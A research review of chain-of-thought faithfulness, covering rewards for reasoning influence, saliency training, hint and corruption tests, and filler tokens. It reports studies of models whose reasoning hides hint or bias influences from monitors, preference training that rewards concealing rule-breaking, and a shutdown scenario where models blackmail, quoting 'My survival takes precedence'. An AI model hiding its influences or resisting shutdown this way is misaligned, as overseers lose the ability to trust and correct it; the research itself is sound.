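A reward for influence would be unnecessary if ordinary training already made models rely on their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with a measure they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace off after each token k and record $p_k$, the probability the model then gives to its original answer. With $p_T$ for the probability after the full trace,

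$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 afterwards, each cut in the first half contributes 0.37 (with natural logarithms) and CIR is 0.18. If the jump comes after nine tenths of the trace, CIR is 0.33. CIR therefore partly measures how late the model settles on its answer. A trace that reaches the answer halfway and spends the rest checking it scores lower than one that doesn't check.

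A second measure is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the trace, and another model, GPT-4o mini, works out the answer from what remains. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer with and without seeing the question.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained to answer directly were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. The model therefore seems not to have needed its reasoning text on the low-scoring tasks, as the scores indicated. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace for one number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder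 copied from its instructions.

Outcome rewards can also raise CIR and SR. On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Among the 40 tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This suggests that models come to depend on written reasoning when they can't learn the task without it.

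When Yu and colleagues added CIR to the outcome reward, both CIR and SR rose, although SR was not part of the reward. Adding SR instead also raised both. Final accuracy stayed about the same, including in three further training runs with the CIR reward. Because a model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, they also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, much like the extra numbers and symbols in AtManRL.

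The rise in SR under the CIR reward is better evidence than a rise in CIR alone, because the model's text became more useful to a reader without access to its internals. But length could explain some of the rise. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation with trace length was 0.7 for CIR and 0.59 for SR. Longer traces tend to get higher scores, the opposite of the problem with AtManRL, and Yu and colleagues do not compare their rewards with a plain reward for length. They also call reasoning with a high CIR faithful without testing whether it leaves out hints or other influences. A trace that argues step by step for a hinted answer could score well on both measures.

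Training a model to imitate a stronger model's traces can also raise these scores. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, then used only the outcome reward. With 64 traces, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and SR at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy also improved with 64 or more traces. The higher influence here came from teaching the model a way to work through the tasks.

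### Forcing the answer through the reasoning

A reward encourages the model to use its reasoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, leave it less choice. When the model writes its answer, a mask sets the attention from the answer tokens to the question to zero, so the answer has to come through the reasoning. On multiple-choice tasks the answer options stay visible. Before that, they fine-tune the model on examples that teach it to follow the reasoning. Some pair a question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, some add a misleading cue to the question, and some leave the question out. (Jia and colleagues block the same attention path during the training update and leave the reward alone.)

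Wang and colleagues score the result with four tests. The first replaces the reasoning with dots and the second cuts it short. The third swaps in reasoning for a different answer, and the fourth keeps the reasoning but swaps the question. They combine the results into a single score between 0 and 1, and CASE came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 37% over the best rival in each. Accuracy was about the same as that of the strongest rivals. For Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of science questions, they also tested the two parts of the method separately:

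| Version | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.217 | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Both | 0.646 | 0.650 |

The mask alone gives about 95% of the improvement, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the mask nearly guarantees it. If the model can't attend to the question while answering, replacing the reasoning with dots leaves it little information to use, so the answer will often change.

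Information can also get past the mask through the network's internal activations. The network computes and stores these at each reasoning token while it still has access to the question. They can carry information that the words don't express, and the network can still use them to produce the answer. A planted hint could therefore affect the answer without appearing anywhere in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their definition counts such information as passing through the reasoning, which is reasonable for a claim about the network's structure but not for a claim about what a person can learn from the words alone.

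The individual scores also show how much the measured influence of reasoning depends on the test. On ARC-Easy, replacing the original Llama model's reasoning with dots changed only 4% of its answers, which suggests that the reasoning had little influence. Replacing it with reasoning for a different answer changed 96%, which suggests that it had a lot. These findings can both hold because the model answers easy questions without help but follows an argument when given one. Training would have had a lot of room to raise a reward based on the first test here, but almost none to raise one based on the second.

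### Rewarding where a model looks

With images, a saliency reward can include a view about which influences are the right ones. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained models that answer questions about pictures. For each of about 8,000 training images, a box marks the region that people consider necessary for answering. A saliency map estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the answer by way of the reasoning tokens, and the reward is the share of saliency inside the box:

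$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency over the whole image}}$$

Training with the saliency reward raised this share from 19% to 30% in the seven-billion-parameter model. Training without the reward raised the share to 25%, so the reward accounts for about 5 points. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the reward than without it.

Gong and colleagues describe the outcome as more faithful reasoning, but the box marks where people think the model should look. If a model recognizes a bus stop from the trees behind it, a faithful account would mention the trees, but the reward would penalize this. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, the outcome is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. It may still be worth training for, since a model that looks at the relevant object is less likely to make things up.

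They also argue that the reward discourages shortcuts, because little saliency passes through the reasoning when the model reads the answer directly from the image. But the reward is the fraction of saliency that falls inside the box, so it doesn't change when all the saliency shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the map has 6 units of saliency inside the box and 14 outside, for a reward of 0.30. If a shortcut cuts all the saliency that passes through the reasoning to a tenth, the map has 0.6 units inside and 1.4 outside, and the reward is still 0.30.

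The gain in accuracy has not held up well either. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) retrained Saliency-R1 on a newer model and tested it on 25 benchmarks. The retrained model averaged 63.6, against 63.5 for a model trained without a saliency reward. Saliency-R1 competes with their own method, but they used its published code and a much wider set of benchmarks.

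Their method, Self-Saliency, uses a separate program to find the objects that each reasoning step mentions, and gives the model a higher reward if its attention falls on them. This is closer to rewarding faithfulness than rewarding attention to a fixed box, because it compares the text with the model's internal attention. The average score was 64.3.

A model can raise this reward by attending more to the image regions it mentions, or by changing its text to mention regions it already attends to. To find out which had happened, Berger and colleagues compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. The reasoning had become 35% shorter and referred to larger regions of the image. They gave both versions of the model the same text, so that any difference had to come from attention. In the two attention heads that the reward used, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was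 46.2% both before and after training. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1%.

So the model had mostly changed what it wrote. Some of the shortening may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, not with one trained the same way without the saliency reward. Changing the text to fit the attention is roughly what a reward for faithful description should produce, so it is not necessarily a failure. But a step that mentions "the street" may match the model's attention more easily than one that mentions "the number on the bus", and it gives the reader less to check.

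## Can reasoning text drive an answer and still misdescribe it?

Höth and colleagues want reasoning text that contributes to the answer and also reflects how the model reached it. Saliency measures only the contribution. They hold that it is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which would mean that some influential text is inaccurate and that all accurate text contributes to the answer. The evidence for the first implication is much stronger than for the second. The table gives an example of each combination of influence and accuracy.

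| | Accurate description | Inaccurate or missing description |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | A model decodes a complicated clue in writing and could not have decoded it otherwise | A professor's guess steers the reasoning, which never mentions the professor |
| Low influence | A model can solve an equation internally but writes out the same steps anyway | A model writes that its survival comes first, but resorts to blackmail about as often without that sentence |

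When a model needs its reasoning text, the text is usually informative. The best evidence is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR gave several models maths problems they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it.

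A model that can't do a calculation internally has to write out the intermediate results, normally in ordinary words and numbers. However, METR's standard for faithfulness was lenient, so a model could say that the numbers came to it in a dream and still pass if it did the sum correctly. When METR asked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complicated clues. Reasoning text can therefore describe a calculation accurately but misstate where its inputs came from.

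### How a hint can work through the text

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with and without a line saying that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked a trace in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the trace's first sentence to the question without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

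The more of the trace Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, even though the hint was no longer there. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning". As the model writes, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider, and the hint shifts each choice slightly towards the professor's answer. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. A person reading the trace can see the argument for the wrong answer but not the hint's influence on it.

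Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect takes each of two paths:

$$\text{hint} \to \text{reasoning text} \to \text{answer} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{hint} \to \text{answer}$$

Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The natural direct effect (NDE) adds the hint to the prompt and keeps the original reasoning. The natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the original prompt and swaps in the reasoning written under the hint:

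$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.15 with only the hint added and 0.60 with only the reasoning swapped. The hint's direct effect is then 0.05, and its effect through the reasoning is 0.50.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a statistically significant effect through the text for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions, in traces that did not appear to mention the hint. Whether this path or the direct one was stronger depended on the model and the questions. The direct path was usually stronger when the hint was an answer written in the question's metadata, while the path through the text was usually stronger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the answers in worked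 examples. Some of these traces may have mentioned the hint, because the program used to detect mentions found only 31% of them in a manual check. This is less of a problem for Macar and colleagues' result because they picked their traces by hand.

These experiments suggest a simple argument that saliency can't be sufficient. Take the extreme case in which the hint acts only through the text. For any version C′ of the reasoning, including versions with tokens missing, the answer's probability is then the same with and without the hint in the prompt:

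$$p(A \mid P_{\text{hint}}, C') = p(A \mid P_{\text{no hint}}, C')$$

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values depend only on these probabilities, so they are also the same. Now suppose the model happens to write the same trace once with the hint and once without it. The trace leaves out a decisive influence in the first case and not in the second, yet every token gets the same score in both. Better attribution methods would not help, because the missing information concerns how the prompt affected the reasoning. (Zaman and Srivastava would call the trace incomplete and not unfaithful, but the score misses the omission under either name.)

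Real prompts contain influences of this kind too. Macar and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, and changed only the name on the résumé. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tasks. The reasoning included other considerations, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, and their frequency varied with the name. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women's and White men's names.

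The 77.5% comes from a regression, which doesn't separate sentences that cause a decision from sentences that announce it. For instance, "Therefore, the answer is no" appears with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues also estimated effects by regenerating the text from each sentence. Kinds of sentence that were more common for one group tended to shift the decision in the direction of the known bias, but the correlation was only 0.25.

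### Useful tokens that don't describe anything

The text in nudged reasoning at least concerns the question, but meaningless tokens can also help a model. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a row of digits, and the model adds them position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify, because 0 + 7 + 3 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in zero. The model was always right when there was a row of dots between the question and the answer, but it did poorly without the dots, even after five times as much training.

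The dots help because the network computes something at every token, including a dot. At each dot, it can add one pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. The model learned to do this only when its training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent sums; ordinary step-by-step solutions didn't work. Dots can't replace all written reasoning, because they give the network more parallel computation but no way to feed a result back in as a new token. Commercial models at the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

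Some newer models do gain from meaningless filler, such as dots, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. They then copied the activations stored at the dots for one problem into another problem with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the answer 35% of the time. The model gave the first problem's answer in 6% of cases, and on average that answer moved from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

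A high saliency score for the dots as a group would therefore be correct, because the dots do influence the answer. But the information is in the activations, and none of it appears in the text. Brauer and colleagues could recover most of the hidden values from the activations, but only with access to the model's internals. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a reader takes those tokens to mean. Saliency measures how much the tokens influence the answer, not whether the text is faithful.

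In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied tokens whose meaning is clear but wrong. They trained three models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The first learned from correct paths alone, the second also saw records of a standard search algorithm solving each maze, and the third saw correct paths paired with search records from different mazes. The models solved 10.0%, 79.9% and 83.3% of new mazes, respectively. When the third model found a path, the search record it wrote first was never valid for that maze.

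This experiment is weaker evidence than the dots experiment for the claim that inaccurate text can drive an answer, because it compares models trained on different data. It shows that learning to write irrelevant records improved accuracy, but not that any particular answer depended on the record before it. Even a valid record would not have proved faithfulness, because the checking program compares the text with the search algorithm's rules, not with what the network did.

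Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their models further with an outcome reward. For one model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. For a model trained on more regular mazes, that share stayed at about 97–98%. The outcome reward seems to allow the text to drift from its meaning without always causing that drift.

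### Accurate text with little influence

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) accept something close to the view that reasoning text must influence the answer to be faithful. They delete one sentence of reasoning at a time and call the reasoning "decorative" if deletions rarely change the answer and the reasoning as a whole doesn't improve accuracy. When judging the tone of film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of deletions, and GPT-5.4 did so after 0.1%.

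One of Basu and Chakraborty's examples is a medical question about a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus first wrote that the hearing damage points to the drug cisplatin, and then that cisplatin works by binding to DNA. Deleting either step left the answer unchanged. They count this as unfaithful, but both steps name cisplatin, so either one alone gives the model what it needs. The steps are also medically sound, but neither that nor the deletion test proves whether the model followed them.

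Basu and Chakraborty have a separate category, "scaffolding", for reasoning that improves accuracy although no single step matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of grade-school maths problems with written steps and 2% without, but rarely changed its answer when one step was missing. The 2% is suspicious because, without written steps, the model also got between 0% and 3% on the film reviews, where guessing between two options would give about 50%. It was most likely failing to give an answer in a usable form, so the benefit of written steps is probably overstated.

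The systems of equations are a better example of accurate text with little influence, because Brauer and colleagues examined what the network computes. When DeepSeek V3 answers without filler or written steps, the intermediate values appear in the network in the expected order, from earlier layers to later ones. If the model wrote out those values for an equation it could already solve, the text would match a computation it can do internally, and deleting the text might not change the answer. This inference rests on averages over 500 problems, so it may not hold for each one.

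Self-checks also tend to score low. Suppose a model finds the third side of the triangle, then writes "check: 25 + 144 = 169, which is 13 squared". The check found no error, so removing it leaves the answer at 30. It was still part of how the model works, because a failed check would have led to a different answer. If checks catch an error in one trace out of twenty, they matter to the model's accuracy, but their score on any of the other nineteen traces will be close to zero.

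Text with little influence can also be inaccurate. Macar and colleagues tested four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Some reasoning traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers regenerated the text until such statements no longer reappeared, the models' choices hardly changed. Removing statements that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the statements about survival were rationalizations, because the prompt might create the motive whether or not the model writes it down.

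### Is influence necessary for faithfulness?

A defender of the necessity claim can reply that text the model doesn't use is at best a correct report of the computation, not the computation itself. If a model uses its written steps, mistakes in them tend to produce wrong answers, so an outcome reward discourages those mistakes. Nothing similar keeps unused text accurate. METR similarly recommends treating the reasoning less as a story about what the model did and more as a scratchpad, which is most informative when the model needs it.

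But the reply doesn't successfully defend the claim. A correct report is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and it gives a person monitoring the model the information they mainly want. If the definition of faithfulness requires the model to use the text, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could support it. Even then, the claim would apply only to the text as a whole, because redundant statements can each score zero.

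Low saliency should count against the reasoning text when a problem is too hard for the model to solve internally, but it means very little on an easy problem. If the text has no influence on a hard problem, something else produced the answer.

### How the score could rise by itself

A model could raise its saliency score in at least four ways that would not make its reasoning more faithful.

Writing less is the best documented of these, as AtManRL's shorter traces show. *AttnPO* (Nie et al.) even uses attention to guide training specifically to cut redundant reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) shows why this need not affect faithfulness. It separately identifies the efficient share of a trace's predictive information, which is in steps that lead to the answer, and the faithful share, which the meaning of the steps accounts for. Suppose a trace has 10 units of information, 6 of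 them in steps that lead to the answer, and meaning accounts for half the information in every step. Cutting the other steps raises the efficient share from 60% to 100%, but the faithful share stays at 50%.

Training could also favour denser text. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that keeping only the numbers and symbols in the reasoning had little effect on performance. Models could also store whole numbers in special tokens that mean nothing to a reader, and this worked better than ordinary reasoning on five-digit multiplication. The numbers and symbols in AtManRL's traces were still readable, and it is conjecture that training would go further and produce a code that readers can't understand.

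Another possibility, also conjecture, is that the model learns to state its answer just before giving it. If the reasoning ends with "so the perimeter is 30", the model can copy the 30, and a method that suppresses attention would probably score that token highly. In a long trace this might lower the average score, because the earlier working would become less necessary. The average would be highest if the model dropped the working and kept only the result. The outcome reward would prevent this on problems where the model needs the working, but not on problems it can solve without it. With a score like CIR, which rises when the answer becomes probable late in the trace, the model could also raise its score by leaving a result it has already computed until the last line.

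My biggest worry is that saliency training could stop the model from correcting itself. Checks that find no error have little influence on the answer, and neither do steps that the model later abandons, so dropping both would raise the average influence. AtManRL's gain on mistake injection could mean that the model relies more on its reasoning, or that it has become worse at noticing and correcting the inserted mistakes. Basu and Chakraborty report that models whose answers depend more on individual steps are also more likely to give in to a user's wrong suggestion, which fits the second explanation. But the drop in "Wait" that Macar and colleagues observed came from hints, and it is unknown whether saliency training has the same effect. Counting such words before and after training would be an easy first check.

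In all four cases the text changes, but training can also change the scores more directly. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that training can shift attention scores while predictions stay much the same.

### Preference training and a proposed remedy

Other common kinds of training can also make explanations less faithful. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback both weakened the causal chain from the instructions through the reasoning to the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied preference optimization, which trains a model towards responses that people, or a reward model standing in for them, prefer. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the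 response but no information about how the model reached its answer. Its score therefore drops if the response discloses that the model broke a rule, but stays high if the response leaves that out.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this in two settings with Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, without relying on stereotypes. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer, did not say it had used the solution or the stereotype, and gave a different answer once they removed the solution or replaced the profession with a neutral word.

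The proposed remedy gives the reward model this causal information. If removing the cue changes the answer, a program adds a sentence to the response stating that the model used the cue, so the reward model can penalize the response. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer matched the cue and the new one doesn't. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model always picks its most probable next token.

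| Training | Maths, larger reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model | Maths, smaller reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 27.2 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Admission added if the answer changes | 28.3 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 8.0 |
| Stricter version | 23.6 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 7.4 |

The ordinary reward clearly increased unfaithfulness in only one of these four comparisons, the pronouns with the larger reward model. When Ferreira and colleagues took the majority answer from 16 responses, the increase on the maths problems was much clearer, from 27% to 34% with either reward model. The harm therefore depends on the reward model and the task. The remedy worked well for the pronouns but had little effect on the maths.

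The program adds the admission even if the model has already admitted using the cue, so the reward discourages using the cue at least as much as hiding it. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model relying less on stereotypes, which is desirable but different from explaining itself more honestly. Admissions also typically became more common.

Unlike AtManRL, this remedy uses attribution to measure how a cue in the prompt affects the answer, whether or not the effect passes through the reasoning, and then checks the answer against the cue. It can therefore detect a hint that influences every step, which a score for the reasoning tokens can't. But someone has to know which cue to look for and be able to write a version of the prompt without it, which is easy for a planted solution and much harder for an influence that nobody has thought of.

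## Which behavioural tests measure faithfulness?

Saliency can't show whether reasoning text is accurate, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether saliency training works. Most use behavioural tests, in which they change the reasoning or the prompt, run the model again and compare the results. Some of these tests measure how much the reasoning influences the answer, which is close to what saliency measures. Others measure whether the reasoning describes the model accurately, and a gain on one of those would be much stronger evidence that the training works.

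### Corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four corruption tests that researchers still use. Their main experiments tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, far less than current reasoning models write.

Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer from what is left. Let m(x) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction x of its reasoning. The score is the area over this curve:

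$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - m(x)\big)\, dx$$

A high score means the model settles on its answer late. If m rises linearly from 0.4 with no reasoning to 1 with all of it, the score is 0.30. The model scored 0.44 on AQuA (algebra word problems) and 0.02 on ARC-Easy (grade-school science questions). The CIR score that Yu and colleagues used as a reward is nearly the same test, but it uses probabilities instead of answers.

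In mistake injection, a second model introduces an error into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four. Changing 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%, and because 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%. An unchanged answer lowers the score, whether the model ignored the reasoning or followed it closely enough to correct the mistake. The scores were 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC-Easy.

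Filler replacement swaps the reasoning for a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy, and concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helps. The newer models that Brauer and colleagues tested do gain from dots, so that conclusion no longer holds for every model. Later researchers mostly measure the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, instead of the gain in accuracy.

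In the paraphrasing test, a model that can't see the question rewords the first part of the reasoning, and the original model writes the rest. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall, but it hardly changed on almost all tasks. Of the four tests, paraphrasing comes closest to testing the meaning of the text, but a made-up argument for a professor's answer would still lead to that answer after rewording, just as an honest one would.

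Lanham and colleagues did not present any of these tests as conclusive. Each test can rule out one way a chain of thought might be unfaithful, and the researchers had no independent way to check the results against the model's internal reasoning.

### Easy questions give low scores

Corruption scores depend heavily on how well the model does without any reasoning, because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer however much of the reasoning a researcher removes. In Lanham and colleagues' results, the model's accuracy without reasoning was 28% on AQuA and 96% on ARC-Easy. Ranking all eight tasks by this accuracy puts their early-answering scores in reverse order, with one task out of place.

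Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined this measure in three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, which makes their reasoning look unfaithful. To correct for this, they divided the original score U by N, the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled:

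$$U_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

The score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy before the correction (R² = 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1) but a strong one afterwards (R² = 0.74), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the score measures faithfulness.

Part of the 0.74 probably comes from the correction. On questions with four options, a model that always answers "A" has U = 1 and N = 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has U = 1, but shuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its N is 0.25 and its corrected score is 4. Dividing by N therefore raises the scores of accurate models even if their reasoning is no different. The pattern in Lanham and colleagues' results is better evidence of the problem because it doesn't involve this correction.

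The same problem could make saliency training look better than it is. A model that became worse at answering without its reasoning would score higher on these tests, even if the reasoning were no more accurate. Researchers who report a gain on a corruption test should also report the model's accuracy without reasoning, before and after training.

### Measuring confidence

An answer either changes or stays the same, so tests that count changed answers miss smaller effects. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's confidence with a score called normalized logit difference decay (NLDD). They put an error in one step, delete all later steps, and compare the model's confidence with its confidence after the clean trace. Confidence is the gap between the logit $\ell$ of the correct answer and that of its strongest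 competitor:

$$LD = \frac{\ell(\text{correct}) - \max \ell(\text{other})}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. Ye and colleagues include S, the typical spread of the model's logits, to make different models comparable, but S cancels out because it is the same in every term of the NLDD formula. Only the division by the clean gap makes the scores comparable, and it can produce huge values when the clean gap is close to zero.

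They tested three models on 100 problems per task. The table shows average NLDD on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA). Accuracy was at least 99% in every case shown.

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

On the logic puzzles, Gemma became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that its reasoning was a rationalization. However, a model whose answer didn't depend on its reasoning would score about zero, so a score of −52.5 means the reasoning did influence Gemma. The wording of the errors might also explain the result. They turn statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "no"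 might push a model towards the answer "False".

Deleting the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues point out, a low score could mean that the model hardly uses the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. A high score is ambiguous too, because the model has lost every later step as well as the correct version of this one. Ye and colleagues also report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, but the peaks in their results range from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16.

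NLDD, early answering, mistake injection and filler replacement all measure how much the chain of thought influences the answer. A gain on any of them after saliency training, such as AtManRL's gain on mistake injection, is therefore only weak independent evidence of faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests check whether a model's reasoning discloses something that researchers know affected its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, and found that these features changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

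In the usual version, the model answers a question once without a hint, giving $a_0$, and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer t, giving $a_h$. If the model switches to t, researchers count the hint as having changed the answer. The verbalization rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$V = \frac{\#\{a_0 \neq t,\ a_h = t,\ \text{reasoning acknowledges the hint}\}}{\#\{a_0 \neq t,\ a_h = t\}}$$

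According to Young, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered almost as much as the model. The reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those presented as an answer the model had given before.

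DeepSeek-R1's verbalization rate was 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. A verbalization rate therefore depends on the hints and the standard for judging acknowledgments as well as the model, and means little without that information.

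Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on hints more like those an AI agent might come across. For instance, a model must advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals that the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search, and is either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material. All 15 models were less likely to disclose that they were tailoring the answer when the information came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap in disclosure rates between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models that do well with hints in the user's message may therefore do much worse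 in the settings where monitoring matters most.

Some answers match a hint by coincidence. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 20 of them would have switched anyway because the prompt's wording changed. A model that mentions every real use of a hint would then score 80%. This may be a bigger problem for Gema and colleagues, because their questions have two sides and between 43% and 58% of answers took the side the hint favoured. They excluded questions on which the model gave a firm answer without a hint, but some of the remaining answers probably matched by chance.

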